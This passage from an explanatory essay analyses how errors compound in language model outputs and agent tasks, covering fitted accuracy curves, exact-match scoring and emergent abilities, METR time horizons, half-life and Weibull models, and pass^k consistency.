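Some evidence shows that a mistake in the working doesn't always ruin the answer. In one set of multiplications in *Faith and Fate*, 82.3% of the right final answers followed at least one error in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues attribute this to products the model had memorized, so the model may not have noticed its mistakes. *LEAD* provides stronger evidence. With its method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece Checkers Jumping puzzle 76% of the time, using about 7 million tokens per solution. The model succeeded because the method discarded wrong answers. If every token had needed to be right, the error rate would have been about one in 25 million tokens, which is implausible for a model that always failed without the method.

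The experiments with planted errors showed that earlier mistakes can also make recovery harder. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) examined the last digit of an answer, which a model can work out from the last digits of the inputs alone. Models were still more accurate and more confident about it when the preceding digits of the answer were right. The study calls LeCun's argument "not fully satisfying" as an explanation, because a wrong earlier digit should not affect this calculation. The result also means that models respond differently to right and wrong digits, which they must be able to do before they can notice a mistake.

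Miranda proposes fitting the two-state model to measured success rates at different lengths and comparing it with the exponential and a constant success rate. The essay reports no fitted results, so it offers a test but no evidence yet. The clearest sign of recovery would be a success rate that levels off above zero on long texts.

Miranda expects recovery mainly in systems with a verifier, a program such as the proof checker Lean that rejects invalid steps so that the model can try again. Retrying helps less than the two-state model suggests if the system can't go back on a step it has accepted. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* analyses a system that makes up to R attempts at each of N steps and keeps the first result to pass a check. If the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and a share of at most α of accepted results are wrong, the chance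 of a flawless run is at least

[(1 − ρ^R)(1 − α)]^N.

With 100 steps, 12 attempts per step, a 50% rejection rate and one wrong result in 5,000 accepted ones, this is 95.6%. More attempts reduce the risk of running out, but they don't reduce α, so in the worst case wrongly accepted results still multiply along the chain. A system that can later repair an accepted mistake may do better.

### When recovery is impossible

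Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the output is identical to the official answer. A model can't delete a token it has written, so one wrong digit in the answer is final and r is zero. If the model reasons first and only its final answer is scored, it can still correct mistakes in the reasoning. Errors are then final in only a few tokens of a 5,000-token solution that ends in a three-digit number.

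### Many acceptable continuations

A second reply is that a text can usually continue in many acceptable ways. In a story, hundreds of words may fit at a given point, whereas only one of ten digits is right at each place in a sum. LeCun's tree already contains many correct answers, so this reply implies a smaller e but doesn't change the formula.

Unusual wording is also not necessarily wrong. In *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant accepts that generated text can drift from the training data but disputes that it must then be incoherent or false.

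A small e delays failure but does not prevent it. In the running-sum task, where only one total is right at each step, GPT-5's results implied about one error in 9,800 steps. At that rate, 90% of 1,000-step chains would have no errors, but only about 0.004% of 100,000-step chains would.

### Errors at a few key tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to treating all tokens alike. They argue that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry most of the risk, while syntax and earlier context largely determine the rest. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens, then

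P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens. They cite a measurement that found about 9% of tokens in natural text to depend meaningfully on distant context.

If key tokens were always 9% of a text, k would grow in proportion to n and the decline would still be exponential. The argument holds only if k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues consider k growing with the square root of n, with the logarithm of n, or only up to a limit. The table shows the result in each case if a 1,000-token text has 90 key tokens, e_key is 1% and other tokens are never wrong.

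| Growth of k | Key tokens in 100,000 | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 9,000 | 40% | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Square root | 900 | 40% | 0.01% |
| Logarithm | 150 | 40% | 22% |
| Stops at 90 | 90 | 40% | 40% |

The other tokens must also be almost free of errors. In the last row, one error per 100,000 of them would lower the final figure from 40% to 15%.

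Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the slow growth of k is a hypothesis and that they have not fitted these curves to data. Their evidence is indirect. They cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% while losing less than 1.5% in accuracy. This suggests that a model needs to keep little of what it has read, but it does not measure how many decisions are involved in writing a long text. They also argue that majority voting could not help as much as it does if errors compounded uniformly. But voting is best at removing independent errors, as in the Towers of Hanoi system.

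### Measured curves

The most direct test of the exponential is to measure accuracy at many lengths. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could reason before answering. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a series of linear formulas, a dynamic programming problem, the Towers of Hanoi, multiplication, and three versions of addition: ordinary, binary and with a prescribed method. The study used about 200,000 prompts, typically 200 for each model at each length.

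The simple exponential did not fit well. They propose a formula with two adjustable numbers, r and q, where c is the length of the task (this r is unrelated to the recovery rate above):

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²))/Γ(q/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ the incomplete gamma function. The formula is based on small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. At each step the model should attend to only a few tokens, but it also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. These errors add up, and the model picks a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In the formula, r measures the noise and q is the number of directions in which an error can go. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the errors tend to push the same way, so their typical size grows in proportion to c.

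When q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then drops. On very long tasks it falls as 1/c^q, more slowly than any exponential decay.

The fit was good for nearly all of the 24 combinations of task and model. The fitted values imply that accuracy on the Towers of Hanoi falls to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Gemini Flash and 130 for Gemini Pro. The prompt gave an explicit rule for finding each move, so the researchers attribute the drop to accumulated noise rather than a failure of reasoning.

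However, the formula overestimated Flash's accuracy on short list reversals and failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro switches between methods of addition depending on the length of the numbers. When the prompt prescribed a method, Pro's results fitted the curve, but with a q of 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions. A model in which errors are uncorrelated and grow with the square root of c also fits the data about as well, so the shape of the curve is better established than the explanation for it.

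The explanation did lead to a useful prompt. To help Flash attend to the right digits, the researchers had it write each number as a polynomial, which labelled every digit with its place. The fitted length at which Flash multiplied correctly half the time rose from about 8 digits to 17. For Pro with the ordinary prompt, it was 12.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, also found a plateau followed by a drop. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, without tools, on repetitive tasks. One was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The others were adding whole numbers and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics with a small multiplication table. Not every model did every task. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, typically between 10 and 100 tokens,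 and then fell sharply. Their formula for a sequence of length N is

accuracy = exp(−β × α^(N − 1) × N),

where β is the basic error rate per token and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each extra token. If α = 1, this is the simple exponential. If α is larger, the curve is a double exponential, with an exponent that itself grows exponentially.

The table compares the three shapes, with parameters chosen so that each gives 63% at length 100. The second formula uses q = 2 and r = 0.0001, and the third uses α = 1.05.

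| Length | Simple exponential | Raju and Netrapalli | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 150 | 50% | 36% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% | practically 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.25% | practically 0 |

Both measured curves start above the exponential and then cross below it, so anyone who estimated e from short tasks would overestimate success on longer ones. The two formulas differ most beyond the drop, but a larger q makes Raju and Netrapalli's curve steeper, so similar data could fit either.

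Hou and colleagues also attribute the errors to attention. They treat each token as right or wrong and assume that tokens influence one another at random, as atoms do in a spin glass, a type of disordered magnet. In their model, the prompt makes each token more likely to be right, but the number of pairs that can interfere grows with the square of the text's length, so the interference eventually outweighs the prompt's effect.

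If they are right, splitting a task into separate requests should help. With the values in the table, one run of 200 items would almost never be error-free, while four runs of 50 would all be error-free 92% of the time, ignoring mistakes in splitting and rejoining. Under the simple exponential, splitting would make no difference, because four error-free runs of 50 are as likely as one of 200.

These curves contradict the premise of a constant, independent error rate, but they don't support the idea that recovering from errors keeps accuracy high. That may be because every task required an exact output, and a repetitive string, unlike ordinary prose, can't be continued in many acceptable ways.

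### Exact scoring and sudden abilities

The same multiplication can make progress look abrupt. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and tokens are independent, it gets an exact string of L tokens right with probability p^L. The table shows this for L = 10.

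| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of 10 | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Token accuracy improves steadily from row to row, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even steeper. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.1% gets none right about 90% of the time, so it seems to lack the ability entirely.

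When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this measure is a poor guide to arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The objection is fair as far as usefulness is concerned, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. It doesn't undermine the explanation for the jump in exact score, which requires only that token accuracy rises smoothly and that the exact score follows from it.

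That second condition can fail. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a word-unscrambling task on which exact-match scores rose suddenly with model size, while edit distance improved at first and then levelled off. The two measures were only weakly correlated, so edit distance could not predict when exact-match scores would rise.

p^L also doesn't explain a jump on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and L is 1. A different kind of threshold may cause that jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probability a model gives to the right token can rise smoothly while its accuracy jumps, though it still describes the suddenness as contested. A model that always picks the most likely letter will get a four-option question wrong if it gives the right letter a probability of 28% and a wrong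 one 30%. Raising the right letter's probability by three points can be enough to change the choice, and if this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the score will rise abruptly above chance.

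## Agents on tasks of increasing length

An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. It works in a chain of steps, but the number of steps is hard to predict because agents can solve the same task in different ways. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. It is a horizon length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

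### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's task set, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors make timed attempts at most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable times, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for these. Each agent attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

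The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. In a March research note, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p is then

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had horizons of 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

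A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long an agent works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The 2026 figures and their limits

By May 2026, the tasks were barely long enough to measure the best agents. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

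One reason is that METR has few long tasks and little data on how long they take people. When METR (2026) introduced the current set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result a lot. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few of them. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

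The growth rate of the horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

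METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

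### A half-life for agents

Why should an agent that can do an eight-hour task fail at a 16-hour one, if the longer task is just two shorter ones in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. If that rate is λ, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = e^(−λt).

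This is the multiplication rule with minutes in place of steps. Success falls to 50% when t = ln(2)/λ, which Ord calls the half-life, T, by analogy with radioactive decay. Rewriting the formula in terms of T gives S(t) = 0.5^(t/T), so the task length for success rate p is

t = T × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

| Success rate | Share of the half-life | With a half-life of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
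| 90% | 0.152 (about 1/7) | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 (about 1/70) | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 (about 1/700) | 1 minute |

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The steps can differ in length, provided the chance of success depends only on the total time a human would need and not on how the task is divided.

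### How well the half-life fits

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Judged by eye, they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Ord called for a formal comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 of its 50% horizon, reasonably close to the 0.322 predicted by an exponential curve.

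For Opus 4.6, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is only about 0.10. A 12-hour half-life predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times METR's figure. However, the ratio is a weak test of the half-life because METR does not estimate the two horizons separately. METR (2026) explains that it fits one two-parameter curve to all the data, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

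Failures on easy tasks distort the curve too. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon rose to over two hours, which brought it back to about a quarter of the 50% horizon. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar distortion for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but it failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered its fitted horizon to 59 minutes.

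In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which adds a number k to the half-life formula:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model, around 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the curves for tasks shorter and longer than the 50% horizon.

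| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| 1/10 | 93.3% | 84.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 20.3% | 20.0% | 30.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 20.1% |

The constant-rate curve overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Choosing among the other curves is harder. METR tested several by predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. Its own formula with the same β for every model did best, but several others, including the Weibull, did about equally well. These curves can still give different estimates at high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve, and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR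 doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them.

Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions further by letting task difficulty rise unevenly with the time people need. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. This is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate, under which an agent with a 15-minute half-life should complete 91% of two-minute tasks but 25% of 30-minute ones.

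### Falling failure rates or different tasks

METR's data show whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong, so a curve across tasks of different lengths can't by itself show how the risk of failure changes within one task. A k below 1 may still suggest that agents become more reliable as they work, perhaps because they learn about the task or correct early mistakes.

Differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have a half-life of eight hours. The agent then completes 58% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. A constant failure rate that gave 58% at one hour would give 12% at four hours. Ord had noted this possibility in 2025 and pointed out that each task could still have its own constant failure rate.

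Repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ a great deal in difficulty. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If one half-life applied to all these tasks, all six runs of a task would agree at most 7% of the time. Across the 26 AI systems in their analysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs of a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length.

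### Success at four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue the opposite, that success falls faster than the multiplication rule predicts. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 99 tasks at each of four lengths. Each model attempted each task three times. The table shows the average for all ten models and the results for five of them. The last column is the short-task score raised to the fourth power, because Khanal and colleagues treat the 30–120 minute tasks as about four times as long as the shortest ones.

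| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more | Predicted for 30–120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% | 74.5% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 55.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% | 33.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Average of ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% | 45.6% |

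The main example is Qwen3 30B, which scored 22.2%, compared with the 33.0% the rule predicts. Another is Mistral Nemo, which scored 12.1% on the 5–30 minute tasks, compared with the 28.6% predicted by squaring its short-task score.

The full results don't support a general claim. On the 30–120 minute tasks, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Average success was 50.5%, well above 0.763^4, or 34%, but part of that gap comes from averaging strong and weak models before applying the rule. Applying the rule to each model and then averaging gives 45.6%, about five points below the actual result. On the 5–30 minute tasks, average success was about two points below the prediction (59.8% against 62.1%). Average success rose slightly from the third task length to the fourth.

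Even Qwen3 30B's shortfall could be due to chance. The 95% interval for its short-task score runs from about 67% to 84%, and raising those limits to the fourth power gives a range of 20% to 51%.

The prediction also depends on the exponent. Tasks of at least 30 minutes are at least six times as long as tasks of at most five minutes. With an exponent of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B is 19%, and it scored 22.2%. The longest tasks take at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so a constant failure rate per human minute would limit DeepSeek V3 to 17%, but it scored 79.8%.

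Human time is a poor measure of the number of steps in these tasks. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The researchers estimated the number of tool calls for every task, and using that number as the exponent would test the multiplication rule more fairly.

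### Correlated errors and recovery

Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep declines to correlated errors, which arise because agents tend to persist in their mistakes. But if average step accuracy stays the same, this correlation makes a flawless chain more likely. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when their errors are independent and 90% of the time when the errors always occur together. Self-conditioning can lower success on a long task only if the agent could otherwise have recovered from its first error.

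As evidence of correlation, the researchers report that agents on longer tasks more often failed before finishing even the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, this happened in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. A simpler explanation is that the start of a long task is harder than an entire short one, so step accuracy isn't constant. The test setup may also have cut some long runs short, since it limited the number of steps and stopped a run after 120,000 input tokens.

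Recovery from errors slows the decline in success, which could help explain why the strongest models held up so well. But the study doesn't count corrected errors, so it can't separate the effect of recovery from that of differences in difficulty. On the two longer sets of tasks, giving agents a notepad to help them keep track of their observations barely changed the scores of four models and lowered those of the other six.

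### Succeeding on every attempt

Someone who relies on an agent every day may care less about its average success rate than about whether it can do the same job every time. τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents that talk to users and use tools, introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. This score is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks.

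GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have completed 1.9% of the tasks (0.61^8) on every one of eight attempts. Khanal and colleagues report that the actual rate, known as pass^8, was 25%, though they mislabel it "pass@8".

As with other all-correct scores, the gap arises because tasks differ in difficulty, and those that always succeed count in full however large k is. Suppose an agent always completes a third of its tasks, never completes another third and completes the rest half the time, roughly the pattern METR found for GPT-5. Its average success is 50%, and its pass^8 is

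1/3 + (1/3) × 0.5^8 = 33.5%.

Raising the average to the eighth power gives 0.4%. GPT-4o's τ-bench scores would be consistent with it always completing a quarter of the tasks and completing the others 48% of the time.

More recent models showed the same pattern in the satellite-image test described earlier.

p^k is still the right figure for a different problem. If a shop gives an agent eight different requests drawn at random, an easy first request says nothing about the second. An agent with 61% average success would then complete all eight only 1.9% of the time, even if its pass^8 on repeated requests were 25%.

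### Forecasting real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic marking, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's judgment. METR says its two-hour tasks represent what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The sources measure success differently, so the exact ratios mean little, but a gap that large makes it unsafe to read METR's hours as hours of office work.

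*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four growth models fit METR's past results equally well but give very different forecasts of future horizons.

Many jobs also need much higher reliability than 50%. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 99% horizon would be 35 minutes under a constant failure rate, or about two minutes under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Both figures are extrapolations, and they differ only because of the assumed shape of the curve.

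Splitting a task into parts changes the predicted success rate only if someone can check the parts. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and calculate that this could raise Qwen3 30B's success on the longest tasks from 34.3% to its short-task rate of 75.8%. That calculation is wrong for a task that needs every part. With three independent parts, the chance of completing all of them is 0.758^3, or 44%. If a perfect check caught every failure and each failed part got one fresh attempt, each part would succeed 94% of the time and the whole task 83% of the time.

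The 83% figure holds only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and in the repeated runs it was not. For an agent with GPT-5's pattern of results near its horizon, a retry would raise average success from 50% to only 58%, rather than the 75% expected from independent attempts, because the agent fails a third of the tasks every time. Retrying those tasks is useless unless something changes, such as the instructions, the tools, or the person or model doing the work.
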